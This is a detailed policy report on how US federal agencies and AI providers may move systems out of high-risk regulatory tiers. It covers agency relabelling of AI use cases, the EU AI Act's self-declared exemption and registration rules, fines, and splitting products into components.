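| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Apparently |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the label from a records management system | Apparently |
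| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Moved four uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired | Not as a full deployment |
| State | Retired one use that had been a pilot | No |
| Labor | Paused or ended any use that fell short, without giving a number | No |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, without giving a number | Unclear |

The Department of Energy and the EPA relabelled three uses between them, and the VA took four out of deployment. Among those seven, the displacement rate is 3/7, or about 0.43, if all three relabelled uses belonged in the tier. It is zero if none did, because correcting a wrong label isn't displacement. Seven uses are far too few to generalise from.

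Far more uses stayed in the high-impact tier than left it. The VA filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. But NASA had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use, and the EPA's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce neither posted updates nor answered FedScoop's questions.

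Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by Valerie Wirtschafter, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure counts safeguards still "in process" as missing, which is fair for systems already in use.

Large-scale relabelling is less likely than it first seems, because an agency that can keep the label and leave its forms half empty gains little by removing it. The memo sets no fine, and its main sanction is ending the use, which the agency is largely left to enforce against itself.

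### Why the high-impact share fell

The government-wide inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies labelled 445 (12.3%) high-impact. The share in 2024 was 16.5%, under an older definition that covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In 2025, agencies also placed 110 uses in a new category for those that are presumed high-impact but that the agency has determined are not.

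Much of the fall in the high-impact share came from newly reported uses rather than relabelling. NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425, only one of which was high-impact. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed how it used AI but had begun to report research and development uses (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Adding some 400 mostly research uses lowers the high-impact share even if no agency changes a label.

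The table's 2024 figures come from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, and its 2025 figures come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's data.

| | Flagged uses, 2024 | High-impact uses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 351 of 2,133 (16.5%) | 445 of 3,611 (12.3%) |
| All except NASA | 351 of 2,115 (16.6%) | 444 of 3,186 (13.9%) |
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
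| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 314 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 55 of 238 (23%) |
| Energy | 3 of 79 (4%) | 29 of 340 (9%) |

Without NASA, the share of uses labeled high-impact falls by 2.7 percentage points instead of 4.1, so NASA alone explains about a third of the drop. The number of uses also grew at different rates across the other agencies. If each agency had flagged the same share of its uses in 2025 as in 2024, there would have been about 516 high-impact uses, or 14.3% of the total. The changing mix of agencies therefore explains about half of the drop. This estimate treats agencies outside the twelve in AI Analytics' table as a single group.

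The other half comes from agencies flagging a smaller share of their own uses, and Justice contributed most to it. At its 2024 rate, Justice would have had about 162 high-impact uses instead of 114. Its number of high-impact uses fell while its inventory grew by almost a third. Justice may have added many low-risk uses, which would lower the share but wouldn't explain the fall in number. Energy, whose relabelling attracted attention in April, flagged a larger share of its uses than the year before.

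News outlets give different totals for 2024, which affects how large the fall in the share of flagged uses looks. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported 227 flagged uses out of more than 1,700, and the CIO Council's *AI in Action* put the share at about 13%. The share hardly fell from that level. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* also used the lower total, 1,757, and so reported 105% growth in use cases, while FedScoop reported nearly 70%.

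The lower total comes from OMB's first release of the 2024 data, which was incomplete. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* lists Transportation and Education among the missing departments. Neither had any flagged uses, so they can't account for the 124 that the later version added. But Justice reported exactly 124, which suggests that the first release left it out too. If so, 13% is a poor baseline for the 2025 figures, which include Justice.

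### How agencies read "principal basis"

Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies had cited the "principal basis" test when deciding that a use presumed to be high-impact was not. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI often informs a person who then decides, and it can be hard to tell how much the decision rests on the AI. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

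Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it would cover many more tools. A search engine that finds an applicant's file is part of the process, but few people would want an impact assessment for it. A compromise would be to enforce the existing wording more strictly. The memo says "*a* principal basis", which allows a decision to have several. Brookings, in describing agencies' reasons, gives the test as "*the* principal basis", which allows only one. If a score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview for 60%, the score could well be *a* principal basis, but it can't be *the* principal basis. An agency that requires a tool to be *the* principal basis is applying something close to New York City's rule.

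Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, though some agencies seem to think that having a human reviewer rules this out.

The "principal basis" test is not new. Langevin points out that the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI already used that phrase. Brookings describes the 2024 requirement differently, as covering AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The 2024 rules appear to have used both phrases. If so, dropping the broader "control or significantly influence" narrowed the tier, but by less than a wholly new test would have.

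Parts of the same department have interpreted the test differently. In Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact even though it noted that the output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices listed what seems to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labelled it high-impact. These inconsistencies look more like confusion than a plan, since a department trying to escape the duties would presumably have made its offices agree.

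### Escape or correction?

The best evidence on relabelling comes from Wirtschafter, who tried to match uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the 207 matched uses that had a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained one. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

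Even if all 32 downgrades were improper, reversing them would only raise the 2025 share from 12.3% to 13.2%. But the matching misses any use whose name changed, and it covers only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies delete the column of identification numbers from their public inventories, which removes the easiest way to follow a use from year to year.

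The label change for the two Copilot products at Oak Ridge may well have been an honest correction of a mistake. A general office assistant drafts emails and summarises documents, and a decision about anyone's rights seems unlikely to rest on that work. OMB's guidance treats such tasks as routine enough for agencies to report them collectively, unless a particular use is high-impact. Mistakes have also been common in federal inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories, two of which listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

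The timing doesn't help much in telling the two explanations apart, though it looks suspicious. An agency trying to escape the duties would remove the label just before they took effect, but an honest agency might also wait until then to check its labels. The Department of Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

There is also some evidence that Energy may have relabeled the two Copilot products to avoid work. Agencies have to report on safeguards only for deployed high-impact uses, so an agency avoiding work would concentrate on those, while one correcting mistakes should correct them at every stage. FedScoop's account implies that the two Copilot products were Energy's only deployed high-impact uses. More than two dozen others, for which Energy did not have to report yet, apparently kept the label. This would be strong evidence of avoidance if some of those others were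 also office assistants. If they were, for example, systems that control laboratory equipment, Energy had no reason to relabel them.

Some of the Justice downgrades are harder to defend. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the department, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. Agents may make every final decision about a threat, but the ranking affects which threats they look at first. It is debatable whether that makes the ranking a principal basis for their decisions, but the tool clearly carries more risk than one that drafts emails.

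Downgrades outnumbered upgrades four to one, even though there was far more room for upgrades because agencies had left most of the matched uses unflagged in 2024. Random mistakes should go in both directions, so they can't fully explain the imbalance. A narrower definition would explain it just as well as avoidance would.

The 2024 labels are useful evidence because they cost agencies relatively little at the time. BABL AI reports that OMB gave 206 uses an extra year to comply with the earlier rules. Most officials who flagged a use in 2024 therefore did not have to act on it at once, which is close to the situation imagined at the start, where a party chooses between equally burdensome tiers. That 85% of the matched uses kept the label when the duties came closer suggests that most officials meant it. For the other 15%, several records could help to distinguish escape from correction:

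- The written explanation to the chief AI officer, with its date and its author. An explanation from before anyone had estimated the compliance work is more credible than one from the week of the deadline.
- The state of the safeguards when the label came off. If agencies mostly relabelled uses that had failed a test or lacked an appeal process, avoidance becomes the better explanation.
- Descriptions of how staff used the output before and after the change. If nothing about the work changed, the agency has to argue that the first label was wrong.
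- Logs of how often officials departed from the AI's output. An official who never does may be relying on it too much, whatever the written explanation claims.

For Copilot, the agency would also need to know what staff use it for, because the memo applies to uses, not products. An office assistant would move into the stricter tier if a manager began using it to rank job applicants.

### Disputes since the deadline

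The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general later found a pilot missing from the inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed it was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

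The inspector general has the stronger case, because fraud detection is on the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Still, a properly certified pilot would be exempt from the minimum practices, so the label might have changed little for the time being. The missing entry matters more, because outsiders can't question the label on a system they have never heard of. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found that the SBA did not consistently report its uses. The SBA has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

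Hiring tools may leave the high-impact tier in larger numbers. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most AI for evaluating applicants is not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's own review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. OPM's chief information officer wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating all hiring AI as high-impact.

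OPM may be right that some agencies used the label too freely, and if so, some downgrades may be honest corrections. But OPM also wants agencies to use more AI in hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly affect who gets the job, without having to follow the minimum practices. Agencies that follow OPM's advice can leave the stricter tier without changing their software, as with California's narrower draft.

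No newer government-wide inventory had appeared by 20 August 2026, when AI Analytics last rebuilt its tables, so the effect of OPM's advice is not yet visible. OPM's argument also depends on officials having time to review applicants independently. In October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If nobody has time for an independent review, OPM's own reasoning would put the hiring tool back in the high-impact tier, but the agency would have to change the label itself.

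## The EU AI Act's exemption by self-assessment

Under the EU AI Act, the company that develops an AI system makes the initial decision about whether it is high-risk. Even if the Act lists the system's use as high-risk, the company can declare the system exempt by concluding that it meets one of four conditions, and no authority has to agree beforehand. Staying out of the high-risk tier may save the company hundreds of thousands of euros, whereas a US federal agency that removes a label avoids some paperwork.

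The duties don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet count how many providers use the exemption or how many qualify for it. But the rules already show what penalties a provider could face for a false declaration and which records might reveal it.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6 of the Act determines which systems are high-risk. The steps below follow the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

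1. The provider checks that its software is an AI system at all, which means roughly that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or other outputs.
2. It checks the product route. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product has to undergo an assessment by an outside body.
3. It checks the list route. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider compares them with the system's intended purpose.
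4. If the system is on the list, the provider checks whether it profiles people. If it does, it is high-risk.
5. If it doesn't, the provider may exempt it, provided that it meets at least one of the four conditions.

The exemption applies only to the list route, so a safety component that is high-risk under the product route stays high-risk no matter how small its task is.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the product route by defining a safety function as one that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This excludes AI meant solely for convenience or better performance. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended, so a provider can't leave this route just by changing its description of the component.

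Careful people can disagree at the third step. The list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, and the Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But the example that follows excludes a credit-scoring system for the owner of an unincorporated business if it uses only business data. Two software companies could study this passage and put the same product in different tiers, even if neither was trying to avoid the stricter one.

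### The four conditions

The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions. For each condition, the table gives one system that would meet it and one that would not, based on the examples and limits in the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
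| Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in an official's finished work | Checks a finished decision and offers a substantially different one |
| Detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks to find inconsistencies | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
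| Performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommends an outcome for the applicant's case |

A system that meets one of the exemption's conditions does not have to pass a separate risk test, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. But the Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly, in light of whether the system materially influences the outcome. In a dispute, a provider would probably rely on the first point and a regulator on the second.

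The second condition may prove the hardest to apply. A tool that flags errors in finished work meets it, but according to the draft an improvement should not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. If the tool flags that an official added up an applicant's income wrongly, correcting the sum could turn a refusal into an approval. On a strict reading, a tool's claim to the exemption weakens as it catches more errors that change outcomes.

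Whether a system meets the fourth condition depends on how close its task is to the final decision. Indexing and searching normally count as preparatory because they organise the material without assessing it. A search tool that shows an official ten files out of 500 is harder to classify, since the official may never open the other 490. Such a tool is plainly preparatory if it finds every file with a given reference number, but if it picks the ten strongest cases, it has already made part of the assessment.

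### Why the exemption rarely helps hiring software

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. A customs system that estimates whether a shipment breaks import rules does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling either, if nobody uses the result to draw conclusions about them.

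Software that ranks job applicants almost certainly profiles them, because it predicts how well each would do the job. Its provider can't use the exemption even if the software meets one of the four conditions. The profiling exclusion also protects the people who make the decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

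In hiring, this leaves the exemption mainly to tools that do clerical work, such as converting files or finding duplicates. To keep selling a ranking tool without the high-risk duties, a vendor would have to argue that the tool's intended purpose keeps it off the list of high-risk uses.

### What a disclaimer can and can't do

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. The same text-matching software could be high-risk if its provider sells it for ranking applicants, but not if the provider sells it for searching old contracts. This gives providers considerable influence over the tier, though they have to be consistent.

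Suppose a vendor's terms of service forbid customers to use its software for hiring, but its website shows a recruiter comparing candidates with it. The European Commission considers the disclaimer insufficient because the overall presentation still promotes that use. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. This follows fairly directly from the Act, which defines intended purpose by the provider's sales material as well as its instructions.

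The Commission's draft guidelines go further with general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Many popular chatbots could be high-risk on this reading. It is open to legal challenge because the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, as use *outside* the intended purpose. A provider could argue that using its chatbot to rank CVs is misuse it foresaw but did not intend. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

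A provider that does exclude hiring consistently may pass the duties on to its customers. Under Article 25, an employer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but regulators will find it much harder to identify all these employers than a single vendor. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot on her personal account, even her employer may not know. The risky use continues with less oversight than before, even though the vendor has described its product accurately.

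The draft guidelines on high-risk classification could still change. The European Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and does not appear to have issued a final version by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers other new guidance under the Act, including a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but mentions no final guidelines on classification.

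### Why a human reviewer doesn't change the tier

The Commission's draft classifies software by its purpose, whereas New York City's law, California's rules and the US federal memo apply according to how far a decision depends on the software. Software that ranks people still does so when a person checks the ranking, so the check does not affect whether the use is on the list. Human oversight is also a duty for high-risk systems, and it would be odd if performing that duty released a provider from the tier.

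A person's role can still help show that a system meets one of the four conditions. For instance, a provider relying on the second condition has to show that a person finished the work before the system began to improve it. But the provider can't make a system exempt simply by requiring human involvement.

All four employers in the earlier comparison of New York, Colorado and California would be using a high-risk system in the EU. The Commission's approach therefore gives nobody a reason to appoint a reviewer in name only. It is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can read a vendor's brochure and test its product without finding out how recruiters reach their decisions.

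The drawback is that an employer gets no credit for relying less on the software. This matters less than it would in New York, because the EU places many of the duties on the provider, which doesn't control how much weight each customer gives a score.

### The dispute over registration

The Act requires a provider that claims the exemption to write an assessment before the system goes on sale and to register the system in an EU database. The assessment must cover the system's intended purpose, why its use is on the high-risk list, which exemption condition the system meets, and why it does not profile people.

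On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the duty to register exempt systems, as part of a package of amendments marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*. It argued that these systems do not pose a significant risk, so registration was a disproportionate burden on companies. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and give it to the authorities on request.

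This argument assumes that the exempt systems really are low-risk, which registration would help outsiders check. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies objected that abolishing registration would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption wrongly to avoid public scrutiny, a form of what this report calls displacement.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept registration in a simplified form. They call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but agree with the Commission that the original requirements were heavier than necessary.

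Since the simplification, a provider's entry no longer has to summarise the grounds for claiming the exemption or list the member states where the system is available (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It still has to give the system's name, its intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on.

Dropping these two items saves providers little work. They have to write the full assessment anyway, so a short summary would take perhaps an hour, and they presumably know where they sell their products. The loss to everyone else could be larger. A rejected applicant or a journalist will be able to see that a provider claims its system performs a "preparatory task", but not why. A national authority can request the full assessment, but it can no longer use the database to see which exempt systems are on sale in its country. For systems used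 in policing, migration and border control, the entries go into a section of the database that the public can't see.

### New dates and systems already on sale

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. The lawmakers' main reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply the rules. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research.

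From December 2027, providers must also document and register exempt systems. They could prepare their assessments earlier, but they are not yet required to.

Systems already on the market on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment, a provider that lawfully sells a single copy before the date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

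This transitional rule could lead a provider to bring a launch forward to November 2027, or to delay a redesign that would subject its product to the new rules. Such a delay is less of a concern for products that imitate existing ones than for older systems whose redesign would make them fairer or more accurate, because users of those older systems would be left with the worse version for longer.

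Researchers could look for such an effect the way economists looked for French firms with 49 employees. A surge of launches in the weeks before the deadline, followed by a dip, would suggest that providers were responding to the rule. Launches of AI products that are not on the high-risk list would make a good comparison group, since the deadline does not affect them.

### Which ways out leave a record

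Yew and colleagues identify three targets of avoision: the Act's scope, its exemptions and its categories. These targets help to show what the database will miss. In each case, a firm may change its organisation or its technology.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category. The exemption is unusually visible, because a provider that uses it has to state in writing that the system's use is on the high-risk list and then enter its own name in a database that regulators can search. A provider that describes its product's purpose so that it never matches the list does neither. Splitting a product into parts is a separate problem, and the Commission's draft would assess linked parts together.

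A provider that honestly believes its system qualifies for the exemption has little reason to mind registering, but one that wants to avoid attention would do better to argue that its system was never on the list of high-risk uses, which leaves no public record. Registration could therefore push some doubtful cases out of the exemption and into that route. Abolishing registration wouldn't help, because then neither route would leave a public record. But a small number of registered exemptions could mean either that few providers wanted to leave the high-risk tier or that most of those who left did so another way.

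The US federal inventory counts the uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. The EU database might offer similar figures, which would show how often providers claim the exemption, and a sharp change over time would be worth investigating. An authority could also examine 100 exempt systems chosen at random. If it overturned 15 of the exemptions, that 15% rate would be a much better estimate of misuse than any count of complaints, though it would cover only the providers that registered.

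There is still no good way to measure avoision under the Act. Displacement through the exemption is so far only suspected, and a provider that claims the exemption may qualify for it.

### What a false declaration could cost

Authorities can challenge an exemption under Article 80 of the Act. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly classified it as not high-risk. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply.

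Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If €15 million replaces the €35 million used near the start, and the compliance cost stays at the high estimate of €400,000, the break-even chance of detection rises from about 1.1% to

p = 400,000 / 15,000,000 ≈ 2.7%.

This calculation leaves out two features of Article 80. First, a provider that the authority catches still has to comply, so it pays the €400,000 late instead of saving it. Second, the Article seems to reserve fines for providers that misclassified a system *in order to* circumvent the rules, or that fail to comply once the authority has told them to. A provider that corrects an honest mistake apparently pays no fine, and tax law treats honest misreadings in much the same way.

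Let q be the chance that an authority that catches a provider can also prove that it meant to circumvent the rules. The provider's expected cost is then p × (C + q × F), and the break-even chance of detection becomes

p = C / (C + q × F).

The maximum fine also depends on the size of the company. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is *lower*, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. The table shows the maximum fine for three providers.

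| Provider's annual turnover | Maximum fine | Break-even if intent is always proved | Break-even if intent is proved in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small firm) | €300,000 | 57% | 93% |
| €500 million (large firm) | €15 million | 2.6% | 21% |
| €10 billion (large firm) | €300 million | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Surprisingly, the small firm's maximum fine is lower than its estimated cost of compliance, so the fine deters it only if detection is more likely than not. In practice, compliance may cost a small firm with a simple product much less. But the result suggests that the headline figure of €15 million is a poor guide to start-ups' incentives.

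Besides any fine, a provider that has to withdraw its product may lose customers and face claims from those that relied on its classification. The Commission encourages companies to check the database before buying an AI system, and a cautious buyer may refuse one whose exemption looks doubtful. For a provider that sells mostly to banks or governments, these risks could be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

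Intent will also be hard to prove. The best evidence is likely to be the provider's own assessment, written before the system goes on sale and with the knowledge that an authority may read it. A careful assessment could protect a less honest provider as well as it helps an honest one show good faith. Authorities would learn more by comparing the assessment with the provider's sales material.

### Critics, companies and Korea's alternative

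The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that lobbying by technology companies and member states weakened the Act. She criticises its weak oversight, broad exceptions and reliance on self-certification. The exemption in Article 6(3) illustrates all three concerns, because the company that saves money from a lighter tier also decides whether its system qualifies. The law firm Freshfields describes the exemption as letting providers "self-declare" that their systems are not high-risk.

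The Commission's narrow reading of the exemption and the decision to keep the registration requirement have addressed part of this criticism. The central part still applies, because no independent person has to review the classification before the system goes on sale.

Companies' case for the exemption starts from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have made every system on the list high-risk. Industry groups objected that this would impose heavy duties on software that merely operates in a sensitive area. A university that uses software to sort applications by degree level does not need the same safeguards as one that lets software choose its students. If the sorting tool had to meet every high-risk duty, its provider might withdraw it, and admissions staff might paste the applications into a chatbot instead. A well-drawn exemption can therefore reduce displacement by excluding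 uses where the duties would achieve little.

That argument is a good one for having an exemption, but it doesn't show that providers should grant it themselves. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have required providers to notify the national authority when they considered a listed system exempt, and the authority would have had three months to object. The final Act requires only documentation and registration, which is quicker for providers and much less work for authorities that were late getting started.

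South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to check in advance whether their AI is "high-impact" and lets them ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. The EU has no equivalent procedure, though the Commission suggests that providers in doubt contact its AI Act service desk or the national authorities.

Korea's option should help most with honest disagreement. A company that can't tell which tier its credit-scoring tool belongs to gets an official answer before it spends money on compliance. If the ministry publishes its reasoning, other companies with similar tools can use it. The option will do less about avoision, because a company that expects an unwelcome answer doesn't have to ask. Making confirmation compulsory would prevent this but could overload the ministry with simple cases.

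The EU could compromise by requiring confirmation only where mistakes would do the most harm, such as for exempt systems used in policing or decisions about benefits. Authorities would still depend on providers to describe their systems accurately and to admit that the systems are on the list.

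## Splitting one AI system into several

A provider could keep a high-risk use out of the high-risk tier by splitting one system into parts that look harmless separately, even if it describes each part accurately. One part might convert files and another might count years of experience, while together they decide who gets a job interview. A rule that tested only the parts would miss this, so the European Commission's draft guidelines test the combined system. However, they don't settle who is responsible when nobody sells the combined system.

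As of early December 2026, there is no known enforcement case about splitting an AI system to change its risk tier, and no documented instance of a company doing it. This absence is weak evidence of what companies will do, because the EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. Splitting is a plausible way out of the high-risk tier, but the evidence so far is too weak to count even as suspected displacement.

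### A parser, a scorer and a summary writer

Suppose a vendor sells hiring software with three components. A parser reads each CV and puts the degrees, employers and dates into fixed fields. A scorer compares those fields with the job description and gives the applicant a mark out of 100. A summary writer turns the fields and the mark into a paragraph for the recruiter, who interviews the applicants with the highest marks.

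The recruitment examples in the European Commission's draft suggest these results.

| Component | Judged alone | Judged as part of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Probably exempt | High-risk |
| Scorer | High-risk | High-risk |
| Summary writer | Depends on what it writes | High-risk |

The parser closely resembles one of the draft's exempt tools, which organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The scorer can't be exempt because it evaluates people. The summary writer is harder to classify. Software that displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may be outside the high-risk list altogether, whereas software that describes her as a "strong match" is evaluating her. But any summary leaves things out, and one with no explicit evaluation could still sway a recruiter by mentioning a career gap and omitting a promotion.

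Judging the parser as part of the product brings it under the high-risk duties. This matters because its errors become more serious when the scorer relies on its output. Suppose the parser fails to read 4% of CVs, mostly those with unusual layouts. If recruiters read every CV, they will probably notice. But if the scorer gives those CVs low marks because the fields are blank, and the recruiter interviews only the top 50 of 1,000 applicants, about 40 people have almost no chance. Separate tests would miss this problem, because the parser would be 96% accurate and the scorer would work correctly on clean data.

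This vendor would gain little from a part-by-part test, because the scorer is high-risk by itself. To avoid a high-risk classification under such a test, the vendor would have to split the scorer too. The scorer might give 5 points for each matching skill, 4 for each year of experience and 10 for a degree in the right subject. The vendor could replace it with one tool that lists matching skills, another that counts years of experience and a third that sorts degrees by subject, then calculate the score in a spreadsheet. An applicant with six matching skills, five years of experience and the right degree would get 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 points either way. Each tool would appear to report only facts, and the spreadsheet may not be an AI system, because it applies a fixed formula and infers nothing.

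### The whole-system rule

The Commission's draft treats several AI systems as "a single AI system" when their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". The Commission's stated aim is to prevent circumvention of the classification rules by system design. A component that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of the decision.

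Under this rule, breaking up the scorer achieves nothing, because the three tools' outputs jointly determine the order of the list and the vendor configured them for hiring. The vendor could object that the rule refers to several *AI* systems and that the spreadsheet, which does the ranking, isn't one. That seems a weak argument, since the spreadsheet only adds up the AI tools' outputs. The argument would be stronger if the employer had written the spreadsheet, because the vendor could then say it never intended the combination.

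The influence doesn't have to be decisive. For recruitment, the draft requires only that an evaluation "appreciably influences" the decision, for example by producing a shortlist.

Strictly procedural or preparatory functions remain eligible for the exemption if they are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and don't "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case". Freshfields reads this as a limited carve-out. The parser fails the second condition because it supplies all the scorer's information about an applicant. A tool that schedules interviews from the finished shortlist should pass, since its output doesn't affect who is on the list.

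The draft also describes parts that need no exemption because they are separable, enter service independently and don't contribute to a high-risk purpose. Providers must register exempt systems but not these parts. A payroll assistant that shares a login page with the hiring product would presumably qualify.

The parser's tier therefore depends on what it connects to. The same code is probably exempt when it fills a database for human readers and high-risk when it feeds a scorer. A developer that sells the parser separately may never learn which of these uses its customers have chosen.

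### Agents and their linked actions

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of steps, often using other software. A manager might ask an office agent to arrange interviews with the five best applicants. The agent searches her inbox, compares the CVs, checks her calendar and sends invitations. Most of these steps are routine office work, and the agent may not use any product designed for hiring.

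The Commission extends the whole-system rule to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", but only if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A later paragraph omits this limit and denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, that paragraph would make an interview scheduler high-risk merely because an agent operates it. The narrower version is more sensible, and the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the rule that way, but the final guidelines should remove the inconsistency.

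Even the narrower version depends on someone's intention. The purpose of an agent sold for recruitment is clear. In the manager's case, the agent's provider may have intended only a general assistant, and the manager asked for interviews without thinking about how the agent would choose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, also considers an agent that takes on high-risk work although no operator deployed it for that purpose. He argues that the Act's rules on changes of purpose don't suit systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

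### Who becomes the provider

Deciding that several parts are one high-risk system doesn't show who has to meet the duties. Under the text of the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, another party takes over as provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
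- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The table applies these rules, and the Act's ordinary definition of a provider, to several ways of putting together a hiring system.

| Who joins the parts | Probable provider of the whole | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor adds another firm's parser to its own scorer and sells the product under its own name | The vendor | What the parser's maker has to tell it |
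| An employer builds a ranking tool on a general-purpose chatbot | The employer | Whether the chatbot was already high-risk |
| An employer connects several bought tools without altering any of them | The employer | Whether it has changed any tool's purpose |
| Recruiters use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs | Unclear | Whether this is close enough to a listed use |
| An agent ranks applicants although nobody deployed it for hiring | Unclear | Whether anyone intended the use |

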